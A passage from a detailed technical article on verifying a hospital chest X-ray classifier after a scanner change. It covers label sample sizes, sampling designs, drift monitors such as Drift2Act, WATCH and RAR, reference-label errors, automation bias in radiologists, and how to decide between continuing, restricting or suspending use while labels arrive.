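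| Claim to show | If the truth is | Labels at 5% | Labels at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error below 10% | 6% | 300 | 500 |
| Error below 10% | 8% | 1,300 | 2,140 |
| Sensitivity above 80% | 90% | 1,040 (83 diseased) | 1,750 (140 diseased) |
| Sensitivity above 80% | 85% | 4,600 (368 diseased) | 7,600 (606 diseased) |

The favorable bound of 9.4% required 20,000 unlabeled images, collected over 50 days. Its failure probability was 1%, so it should be compared with the last column, where 500 labels support the same claim about total error without the critic assumption. The hospital takes in 500 images in a day and a quarter. The 1,750 images needed for sensitivity arrive in under five days, and no number of unlabeled images could replace them. Establishing the diagnoses may take longer than collecting the images.

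The table also shows that the number of labels needed rises quickly as the classifier's true error approaches the limit. A classifier with a true error of 8% is still acceptable, but it would pass a test with 300 labels only about 30% of the time. A hospital that expects some deterioration should plan for the larger number of labels from the start.

Labels can also show that the classifier exceeds its limit, which an upper bound cannot do. The same counts allow a second one-sided 5% test, whose null hypothesis is that the classifier is within its limit.

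| Sample | Acceptable | Undecided | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 random images | 0–21 errors | 22–39 errors | 40 or more errors |
| 83 diseased patients | 0–10 misses | 11–23 misses | 24 or more misses |

If sensitivity had fallen to 60%, a test using the labels of the 83 diseased patients would detect the drop about 98% of the time. The rule should specify in advance a second batch of labels for results in the undecided range, and split the 5% error probability between the two tests.

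Labeling 300 images would not be enough to check sensitivity as well. They would contain about 24 diseased patients, and with that few, a classifier with 90% sensitivity would pass only 29% of the time. Even 1,040 images would contain fewer than 83 diseased patients about half the time. The hospital would need to label about 1,240 to be 95% sure of finding 83.

Han and colleagues prove a general version of this for their audit, which uses labeled target cases to set a threshold for every class. If the audit needs b cases of a class that makes up a share π of the stream, 2b/π random labels are enough, provided b isn't very small. For the hospital that would be 2,075 labels, which is cautious because the formula has to hold for any number of classes. In one of their experiments, an audit of 345 classes needed 91 cases of each. When some classes were ten times as common as others, labeling an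 average of 91 cases per class left 59% of the classes with fewer than 91.

A claim about a subgroup's error rate requires 300 labels from that subgroup. If the records show which patients belong to it, the hospital can draw those 300 images directly, which is far fewer than a label-free bound for the subgroup would require.

### Which images to label

The simplest design uses a random number generator to pick from all the images in the data window. Every image has the same chance of being picked, so the share of errors in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the error rate in the window, and the tests above apply without changes. The drawback is that 92% of the labeled images are of healthy patients.

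Stratified sampling divides the images into groups and draws a chosen number from each. It guarantees enough images from every site or age group, but may not greatly reduce the number of labels needed to estimate sensitivity. Labeling more of the flagged images would find more patients with the disease, because 58% of flagged patients have it, but the uncertainty is about the missed cases, which are all among the images the classifier cleared. If the classifier performs as it did on the source data, even the best split between flagged and cleared images would save the hospital less than a tenth of its labels.

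Dividing the cleared images by disease score can further reduce the number of labels needed. If 80% of the misses on source data were in the highest-scoring tenth of the cleared images, the hospital could sample that tenth heavily and estimate sensitivity as precisely with about 500 labels as with 1,040 random ones. About 270 of the 500 would come from the 15,800 lowest-scoring images. Even if none of the 270 was a miss, the 95% upper limit would be about 174 missed cases among the 15,800, enough to lower sensitivity by about nine points. The design therefore gives a good estimate but a weaker guarantee than its standard error suggests. The reduction in labels is also smaller if missed patients get low scores on the new scanner's images.

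### Labeling where the critic disagrees

Another option is to label images on which the critic and the classifier disagree. They disagree on 600 of the 20,000 new images and 400 of the 20,000 source images. With two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so a label shows whether the classifier or the critic is wrong. When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong.

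Before allowing for sampling, the bound assumes a true error of at most 7%, or 1,400 errors among the new images. The table shows two ways the labels could turn out, using invented counts.

| | Source images | New images, assumption true | New images, assumption false |
|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree, classifier wrong | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| They disagree, classifier right | 250 | 300 | 300 |
| They agree, both wrong | 1,050 | 1,000 | 1,900 |
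| Total classifier errors | 1,200 | 1,300 | 2,200 |

Labeling 100 of the 600 disagreement cases would give a quick, rough test of the assumption. If the number of shared mistakes is still 1,050, the assumption holds as long as the classifier is wrong on no more than 350 of the 600. If it is wrong on 90 of the 100 labeled cases, the hospital should expect about 540 errors among the 600. The assumption would then hold only if shared mistakes had dropped to 860 or fewer, which would be hard to explain after a change that made the classifier worse elsewhere.

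A good result on the disagreement cases is much less informative. The last two columns have the same counts for these cases and differ only in the mistakes that the classifier and critic share, which their disagreements can't reveal. A complete test of the assumption therefore also needs labels from cases where the classifier and critic agree.

Such a sample needs reweighting. Suppose the hospital labels 300 images of each kind and finds 150 errors among the disagreements and 15 among the agreements. The raw error rate is 165/600, or 27.5%, which would make an acceptable classifier look unacceptable. But each labeled disagreement represents two images in the window, while each labeled agreement represents about 65. The weighted estimate is 3% × 50% + 97% × 5% = 6.35%. Its standard error is about 1.2 points, compared with 1.0 for 600 random labels. The best split for estimating total error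 would put only about 7% of the labels on disagreements and would need 13% fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same precision.

Reweighting requires a known, nonzero chance of selection for every image. Cases that reach the hospital through complaints or follow-up scans don't meet that requirement. The hospital can use them to detect a failure, but not to show that the error is within tolerance.

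Disagreements are far more useful for choosing between two classifiers, such as the current version and one recalibrated for the new scanner. A label on an image where both give the same answer can't show which is more accurate. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a controller called PORTAL, which chooses among several versions of a classifier as images arrive and stops requesting labels once they can no longer change the choice. On artificially corrupted photographs, PORTAL reached 79.3% accuracy with 612 labels. A rule that used a fixed number of labels on the strongest disagreements reached 79.2% with 7,065.

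The same paper shows how biased sampling can make a large sample worse than a small one. If one version is better by 2 points but the sampling favors the other by 3, the measured difference settles at 1 point in favor of the worse version, and more labels make choosing that version more likely. Outdated labels can also lead to bad choices. When Zhang and colleagues abruptly changed the correct labels without changing the images, a selector that relied on all its old labels requested no new ones, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 23%. Giving old labels less weight brought accuracy back to 68%. If the disease definition changes, the hospital should therefore not pool its new labels with old ones.

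### Combining a few labels with many unlabeled images

Unlabeled images can still reduce the number of labels needed or help decide when to collect them. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) uses them for timing. Its system, Drift2Act, monitors the inputs, the model's uncertainty and any labels that have arrived, and estimates whether a shift is covariate, concept or confined to a subgroup. If the signs of drift grow, it requests more labels from a window of recent cases. It then computes a "risk certificate," the error rate among the labeled cases plus a margin for chance. If the certificate exceeds the tolerance, the system hands cases to people and schedules stronger repairs.

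The system uses the drift signals to set when to label and how many cases to label, but it chooses the cases at random. The proof that the certificate is valid depends on drawing them uniformly, either from the whole window or within groups fixed beforehand. If the system picked the hardest cases for the model instead, the error on the labeled cases would no longer estimate the error in the window.

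Lamaakal and colleagues tested the system on a stream of Camelyon17 tissue images from one hospital after another. The error tolerance was 20%, and labels arrived 50 steps late. A label cost 0.05 units and retraining cost 12.

| Policy | Total cost | Safety violations | Recovery time, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Constant adaptation without labels | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
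| Drift2Act without the certificate | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

The certificate seems to have removed the last seven violations but raised the cost by about a third. However, the figures don't fit the paper's definitions. A violation is a step at which the error exceeds the tolerance, and the recovery time is the number of steps until the error is back within it. A system with no violations should have a recovery time of zero, but the reported value is 62. The ranking of the policies may be right, but a hospital shouldn't cite the reported zero violations as evidence of safety.

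The certificate's margin is also wide, because it has to stay valid however often the system looks. With n labels and a failure probability δ, it is at least

√[ ln(π²n² / (6δ)) / (2n) ].

For 300 labels and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 16 points, so the hospital could not certify an error below 10% even if the classifier got all 300 right. If 6% of the labeled cases were errors, certification would take about 6,600 labels. Spreading δ over many windows, as the full method does, widens the margin further. The single planned test needed only 300 labels because it checks the results once and uses a more exact calculation. A hospital that wants continuous checks would do better with a tighter sequential method, such as the betting limits mentioned earlier.

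Another way to use unlabeled images is to let a second model guess their labels, then correct for its mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses the estimate

error on unlabeled cases according to the second model + (true error on labeled cases − error on labeled cases according to the second model).

Suppose the classifier's error rate on the new X-rays is 9% when judged against the second model's answers. On 300 randomly chosen films with real labels, the error rate is 10% against the second model's answers but 7% against the labels. The second model's answers therefore overstate the error by 3 points, and the corrected estimate is 9% − 3% = 6%. This correction keeps the estimate unbiased however bad the second model is, so the method needs no assumption about the shift.

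A better second model makes the estimate more precise. If unlabeled images are plentiful, the best version of the estimate needs about 1 − ρ² times as many labels as labels alone would, where ρ is the correlation between the second model's predicted errors and the real ones. A correlation of 0.7 would halve the number of labels. The hospital's critic could serve as the second model, but in the example where the assumption holds, its disagreements correlate with real errors at only 0.31, which would reduce the number of labels by about 10%.

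The gains in the published experiments are modest too. In a question-answering test with a language model, the questions became harder at step 200 and the average error crossed its limit at about step 280. With one labeled and 15 unlabeled cases per step, the combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for labels alone. On images with growing noise, the error crossed its limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for labels alone, and a monitor without labels never raised one. The alarms come late partly because the method tracks the average error since monitoring began, so good early results mask later failures. A hospital should restart the average when it installs a new scanner.

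Like D3M, this monitor limits only false alarms, so the absence of an alarm doesn't show that a classifier is safe. To justify keeping a classifier in use, the hospital would have to compute an upper limit from the same corrected estimate instead. The experiments didn't test that use.

If a shift affects only a few patients, random labels may take a long time to find it. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar, 2025) describes a method that splits each batch of labels between regions near cases with large past errors and regions that nobody has checked for a long time. In simulations with 20 labels per step and a sudden change in 1% of the input space, an even split detected the change 38.6% faster on average than random sampling.

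The simulations used mathematical functions with two to eight inputs, and the method could get a label at any point. A hospital can only choose among patients who have come in, and an X-ray has too many dimensions to divide into a grid. The principle may still apply if the hospital groups images by features such as scanner, view and patient age. Pyeon and colleagues got their best results when they used 20% to 50% of the labels on neglected regions, and usually did worse at 80%. As with the critic's disagreements, the raw error rate in such a sample is misleading because the method is designed to find errors.

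### Telling a covariate shift from a concept shift

Labels can also help identify the kind of shift, which affects how to repair the classifier. After a covariate shift, the hospital may be able to reuse old labels with new weights, but after a concept shift some of the old labels are wrong.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two tests side by side, one on the inputs alone and one on labeled cases. The labeled test measures the model's error on each new case and records the share of earlier cases with a larger error. If nothing has changed, this share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. To detect a change, the test can keep a score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 minus the share after each case, so shares below 0.5 raise it. If the share were 0.1 every time, the score would grow by a factor of 1.4 per case and pass 100 after 14 cases. If the test's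 assumptions hold, the chance of the score ever reaching 100 when nothing has changed is at most 1%, so the system can raise an alarm at 100.

Once the input test detects a shift, the labeled test gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. A mild covariate shift then no longer triggers the labeled test, and the results of the two tests together suggest a diagnosis.

| Input test | Labeled test | Diagnosis |
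|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | Covariate shift that reweighting can handle |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for reweighting |
| Quiet | Alarm | Concept shift |

In experiments on three tabular datasets, the labeled test detected concept shifts after 116 to 190 cases on average, while a method that tracked how often the model's prediction intervals missed took 537 to 803. The labeled test is faster partly because it checks for any change in the pattern of misses rather than for an error above a tolerance. A detection therefore gives the hospital reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the classifier is still acceptable.

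The system is least reliable at identifying the type of shift in the hospital's own situation. The new scanner has already set off the input test, so if it also changes how images relate to disease, the labeled test will go off too and the system will report an extreme covariate shift instead of a concept shift. A new guideline that left the images unchanged would set off only the labeled test, and the system would correctly report a concept shift. A second alarm shows only that the relation has changed or that the weights are inaccurate. To find out which, the hospital could compare the labels of new images with those of old images that closely resemble them. If images that look the same now have different diagnoses, the relation has changed.

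### When the labels are wrong

All these calculations assume the labels are correct, but the reference standard may be just another radiologist's opinion. If the reference is wrong on 3% of the images, independently of the classifier's errors, a classifier with a true error of 6% will appear to have an error of 8.6%. Its chance of passing the 300-label test then falls from 80% to about 18%.

Reference errors distort measured sensitivity more because the disease is rare. If the reference labels are wrong for 2% of the healthy patients, those patients make up 1.84% of all images, compared with 8% who are really ill. The classifier correctly calls most of them healthy, but each of those counts as a miss. Its true sensitivity of 90% would appear to be 74%, below the required 80%. A second expert should therefore review at least every apparent miss. Reviewing only the misses would bias the result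 in the classifier's favor, so the hospital should also send a random share of the other images to the same expert.

Mistakes that the reference shares with the classifier are more dangerous, because they hide harm. Suppose the classifier's sensitivity has fallen to 60%, so it misses 40 of every 100 patients with the disease, and the radiologists who supply the labels can see its answers. If they overlook 30 of those 40, the sensitivity appears to be 60/(60 + 10), or 86%, and more labels of the same kind would only confirm the wrong figure. The radiologists should therefore label the films without seeing the classifier's output. That doesn't help if the new scanner blurs small lesions too much for either the radiologists or the classifier to see them. The hospital then needs to check some of the cleared patients against evidence that doesn't depend on the scanner, such as a later diagnosis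 or a CT scan ordered for other reasons. Its estimate should allow for the fact that such patients are not a random sample.

The labels also have to be comparable with those behind the original 6% error rate. If the manufacturer used a panel of three experts and the hospital uses one radiologist, a rise in measured error may come from the difference in labeling. The hospital can check by mixing a few hundred source images in with the new ones, without telling the readers which are which. If the classifier's measured error on the source images is also well above 6%, the difference in labeling explains at least part of the rise.

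## Continuing, restricting or suspending use while labels arrive

The hospital may wait ten days for labels even if it orders them on the day of the alarm, because someone has to establish the diagnoses. In those ten days 4,000 patients, 320 of them with the disease, will have an X-ray, and the hospital has to decide whether to use the classifier on them. This decision requires less evidence than closing the alarm, since the hospital only has to choose the option likely to do the least harm for ten days. A favorable bound too weak to replace labels may still be a reason to keep using the classifier until they arrive.

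### The options and what they cost patients

Continuing to use the classifier unchanged does not harm patients if the shift is benign, but if the shift is harmful, the classifier will keep missing disease until the problem shows up in the labels.

A second reading by a clinician catches some of those misses but also sends more healthy patients for follow-up. At three minutes a film, rereading 400 films a day takes 20 clinician hours.

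The hospital can also exclude the affected scanner or patients and keep the classifier for everyone else. This works if the hospital can tell which images are affected, and sometimes the scanner model is a useful guide. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner model and 6.3% on an older model from the same manufacturer. But the model name may not be enough to identify the affected images. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) covered 498 machines in British breast screening and found that their settings and image-processing software varied, although it didn't measure the effect on AI. In the X-ray case, all 400 daily images come from the new scanner, so excluding that scanner would mean suspending the classifier.

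Returning to an earlier version makes sense if a software update set off the alarm, but not much sense after a scanner replacement, because nobody has tested the earlier version on the new machine either. Going back may also undo improvements that came with the update. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of a commercial product on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave its highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both gave that score to about a tenth of all examinations. If the X-ray classifier's sensitivity differed by as much between versions, the earlier version would miss about 20 more patients in ten days.

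Suspending the classifier means clinicians read every film without it. They may miss more disease than a sound classifier would, and they take longer. In the British breast screening study, the software finished reading a typical case 18 minutes after the scan, while the first human reading came two days later. A two-day wait matters a great deal for a collapsed lung, though little for a slow-growing tumor.

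A suspended classifier can still run silently, with its answers stored but hidden from clinicians. The British study ran its software this way. After about two weeks, the team saw that the software was flagging 11.3% and 12.3% of women at the two screening services, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team reset the threshold before the software influenced anyone's care.

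### Ten days at the hospital

Suppose a classifier normally catches 90% of patients with the disease, a harmful shift cuts this to 50%, and clinicians reading alone catch 85%. A sensitivity near 50% is realistic for software in an unfamiliar setting. *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* (2023) tested a commercial product on 5,722 chest X-rays from British primary care. The product caught 60.9% of cancers (95% confidence interval 50.1% to 70.9%).

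| Missed patients out of 320 | Benign shift | Harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged use | 32 | 160 |
| Suspension | 48 | 48 |

Continuing through a harmful shift misses 112 more patients than suspension does. Suspending through a benign shift misses 16 more than continuing does. If p is the chance that the shift is harmful, suspension misses fewer patients on average when

112 × p > 16 × (1 − p),

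which means when p is above 16/128, or 12.5%. The same threshold follows from the sensitivities alone, as (90 − 85)/(90 − 50). It therefore doesn't depend on how many patients come or how long the wait lasts, although a wrong choice does more harm the longer it stands.

By the earlier calculation, if 5% of harmful shifts pass the bound, the chance of harm after a favorable bound is about 3%. An average of 36 patients would then be missed with unchanged use and 48 with suspension, so the hospital should continue. If 25% of harmful shifts pass, the chance of harm is about 13%, and an average of 49 patients would be missed with unchanged use, which makes suspension very slightly better.

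Unchanged use is the better choice only if fewer than 23% of harmful shifts get a favorable bound, and hardly anyone knows this rate for a real product. Replaying ten harmful shifts without getting a favorable bound wouldn't be enough to settle the decision. Twelve such replays would rule out rates above 22%, which is just enough to favor unchanged use. Twelve replays can therefore support a ten-day decision, though they are far too few to support closing an alarm.

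However, the 3% and 13% concern total error, which can stay within the tolerance even when sensitivity falls to 50%. If a favorable bound provides no evidence about sensitivity, it doesn't change the chance of harm. If that chance was initially 30%, continuing to use the classifier unchanged would miss 70 patients on average, so the hospital should suspend it or add a second reader.

The hospital also has to wait for the bound, since even the sharper inequality needs five days of images, plus more to train the critic. Until then, it has to decide based on the starting probability. It might reasonably restrict use at first and relax this once it has a favorable bound and a record that covers sensitivity.

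Small changes in the clinicians' performance matter as much as the bound does. The threshold rises to 25% if a backlog lowers their sensitivity to 80%, and falls to 5% if their sensitivity reaches 88%. The hospital should use a figure for its own clinicians under the workload they would face. The new scanner may also make disease harder for them to see.

### How a second reader changes the sum

Suppose a clinician reads every film without seeing the classifier's answer, and the hospital follows up any patient whom either of them flags. The hospital then misses a patient only if both do, so it misses no more patients than either would alone, whatever the shift. If their mistakes are independent, the clinician overlooks 15% of the patients the classifier misses, and the hospital misses about 5 patients after a benign shift and 24 after a harmful one. If their mistakes overlap as much as possible,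 it misses 32 and 48, the same as the better of the two earlier options in each case.

So a blind second reading is the best option for patients with the disease, and the hospital can choose it without knowing the chance of harm. But it takes about as many reading hours as suspension and produces more false alarms. The classifier alone raises about 208 in ten days. If the clinicians are wrong on 9% of films, as assumed earlier, they raise 312. Together they raise between 312 and 520, depending on how often they flag the same healthy patients. Real clinicians may add far fewer. In *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (2026), three commercial products made between 65 and 147 false detections per 1,000 examinations, while the first human readers made two.

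The advantage shrinks if the clinician sees the classifier's answer first. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, once without AI and three times with simulated AI results. For four patients with lung cancer, the simulated result was a false "normal." Radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI. With the false result, they missed 33.0% when they believed it would stay in the patient's file and 26.7% when they believed it would be deleted. They missed 20.7% when the software also drew boxes around suspicious areas on other films. These percentages are rough because they come from only five radiologists and four cancers.

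If seeing the classifier's answers raised the X-ray clinicians' miss rate by the same 18 to 30 percentage points, they would overlook 33% to 45% of the patients the classifier missed. After a harmful shift, 53 to 72 patients would then go undetected, compared with 48 under suspension. A second reading is therefore not guaranteed to be at least as good as suspension when clinicians can see the classifier's answers.

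Experience only partly protects readers from wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from simulated AI. Very experienced readers gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a higher error rate than most products in use have.

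There is also evidence that readers can be more skeptical of software than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers overturned a wrong first opinion more often when it came from AI than when it came from a person. They also dismissed a few correct AI findings, which is a reason not to let the second reader cancel the classifier's flags. Hiding the classifier's answers takes little effort, and the hospital then doesn't have to guess how its own readers would respond to them.

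A hospital without 20 spare reading hours a day could have clinicians read only the 10% of cleared films with the highest disease scores, about 35 a day, which would take less than two hours. If 80% of the misses are still among those films, as in the earlier example, clinicians would catch 68% of the classifier's misses. About 10 patients would go undetected after a benign shift and 51 after a harmful one. But a new scanner can also push the scores of diseased patients far below the cutoff. If the misses were spread evenly over the cleared films, clinicians would catch fewer than one in ten of them.

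### Software that chooses the response

Some researchers want software to make the interim choice. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, describe a framework called RAR, which retrains a model only if it passes three gates:

- A detector has signaled a shift.
- At least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels.
- Accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount since before the shift.

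If the detector has fired but one of the other gates fails, RAR alerts a person, increases monitoring and keeps the current model in use. A retrained model must pass a trial on a fifth of incoming cases and then another on all of them. RAR rolls back to the old model if the new one does clearly worse, does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or receives corrupted inputs.

During the hospital's ten days without labels, RAR would send an alert and leave the classifier running. Drift2Act, the system by Lamaakal and colleagues, would instead hand cases to people until labels from randomly chosen cases certified that the error was within the tolerance. In its experiments, a handoff carried a penalty of only 0.3 units, the same as six labels. At the hospital, handing over every case would take 20 hours of reading a day and, if the shift is benign, lead to 16 additional missed patients.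 The 12.5% threshold weighs these losses against the chance of harm, but neither system does.

Sadeghian and colleagues predicted that RAR would beat simpler policies, but their tests on 13 streams of tabular data did not support this. When the penalty for retraining equalled that for one wrong prediction, retraining either on a schedule or at every alarm gave the best average result on every stream. RAR beat both of these policies and doing nothing on only four streams, and only when the penalty for retraining was high. It had to equal at least 41 wrong predictions on one of these streams and at least 237 on another. At the low penalty, removing RAR's trial stage, and rollback with it, improved the results on 11 of the 13 streams.

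These results are a poor guide for the hospital because the scoring treated a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad. Sadeghian and colleagues also warn that automated rollback in healthcare can silently restore a model whose known flaws had prompted the retraining, and they advise keeping a person involved.

Their formulas are more useful because they show how long a repair can take. In the tests, labels arrived 800 cases late, and a full cycle of labeling, retraining and trial took about 6,390 cases, or 16 days at the hospital's 400 images a day. If labels come ten days late, the formulas give about 23,400 cases, or 59 days, because the framework waits for labels once before retraining and again in each of the two trial stages. If the labels show harm on day ten, the hospital may have to make another interim decision, this time for a much longer period.

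### When labels come too late for the usual monitor

Monitoring a classifier's inputs is no substitute for ordering labels quickly. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulated a shift for a classifier that predicts from a survey whether technology workers have sought treatment for their mental health. They gradually weakened the link between reporting that mental health interferes with work and seeking treatment, without changing the distribution of the survey answers. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell from 78% to below 70%, but none of the input monitors reliably raised an alarm.

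The results below are for a monitor that used labels and was set to raise an alarm once precision had dropped by more than 5 points, at 300 cases a day.

| Delay before labels arrive | First alarm |
|---|---|
| None | Day 10 |
| One week | Day 17 |
| One month | None in the 33 days simulated |
| One year | None in the 33 days simulated |

The result follows mostly from the label delay, since labels that come a month late delay the alarm by a month. The hospital would face the same problem if it relied on diagnoses that take 30 days to reach its records. After a harmful shift, before the first of those diagnoses arrived, it would miss 336 more patients by keeping the classifier in use than by suspending it. Even the monitor with instant labels stopped signalling for three steps after its first alarm, so an operator could easily have dismissed that alarm as noise.

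### A written record for continued use

If the hospital keeps the classifier in use, it should write down its reasons before the ten days begin. Otherwise the decision tends to become permanent, because nothing forces anyone to review it. A record for unchanged use might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over the next ten days, unchanged use will on average miss fewer patients than suspension |
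| Assumption | The chance that sensitivity has fallen to about 50% is below 12.5% |
| Evidence | A bound of 9.8% from 2,000 images; the manufacturer's replays of shifts that lowered sensitivity, and how many of them passed the bound |
| Expiry | Day 10, when use stops unless someone signs a new record |
| Labels ordered | 1,240 random films, read without the classifier's answers, with the first 250 due on day 3 |
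| Result that reverses the decision | Six or more misses among the first 20 diseased patients, or 24 or more among the first 83 |
| Authority to stop use | The head of radiology, with a named deputy for nights and weekends |

The claim only compares two options for ten days. It doesn't declare the shift benign, so nobody can later cite it as a reason to cancel the labels. The assumption is a probability that a colleague can dispute. If the manufacturer can't supply the replays listed as evidence, the bound alone doesn't support the assumption, and the hospital should choose a second reading or suspension instead. The evidence should also include anything that counts against the claim, such as a label-free estimate of sensitivity near 60%. If clinicians have time for a blind second reading, the record should explain why the hospital decided against one.

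The first 250 films, about 20 of them from patients with the disease, are used to detect a severe drop in sensitivity early. A sound classifier misses six or more of 20 only about 1% of the time, while one whose sensitivity has dropped to 50% does so about 98% of the time. The hospital can therefore detect a shift this severe within days, long before it has enough labels to show that the classifier is acceptable. This early check can't raise the chance of wrongly clearing the classifier, because it can only stop use. If the full sample gives an undecided result, the hospital can add a blind second reader until the next batch of labels arrives.

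The last item may need more than one name. Health Data Management distinguishes the power to override a single result, the power to suspend a device across a unit and the power to bring it back, and suggests drills to test whether the arrangement works. Whoever restarts the classifier should need evidence that the cause of the suspension is gone. Sadeghian and colleagues built a data stream to show why a fixed waiting period is a poor substitute for that evidence. In all 30 runs, a system that waited a set time after a data fault was still locked when a real shift arrived, while one that resumed once the data were clean was ready.

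Signing the record doesn't replace any duty to report a malfunction or inform the manufacturer. If the labels haven't arrived by day ten, the hospital shouldn't renew the record on the same evidence. It should suspend the classifier or add a blind second reader, because under a harmful shift, each further day of use would miss about 11 more patients than suspension would.
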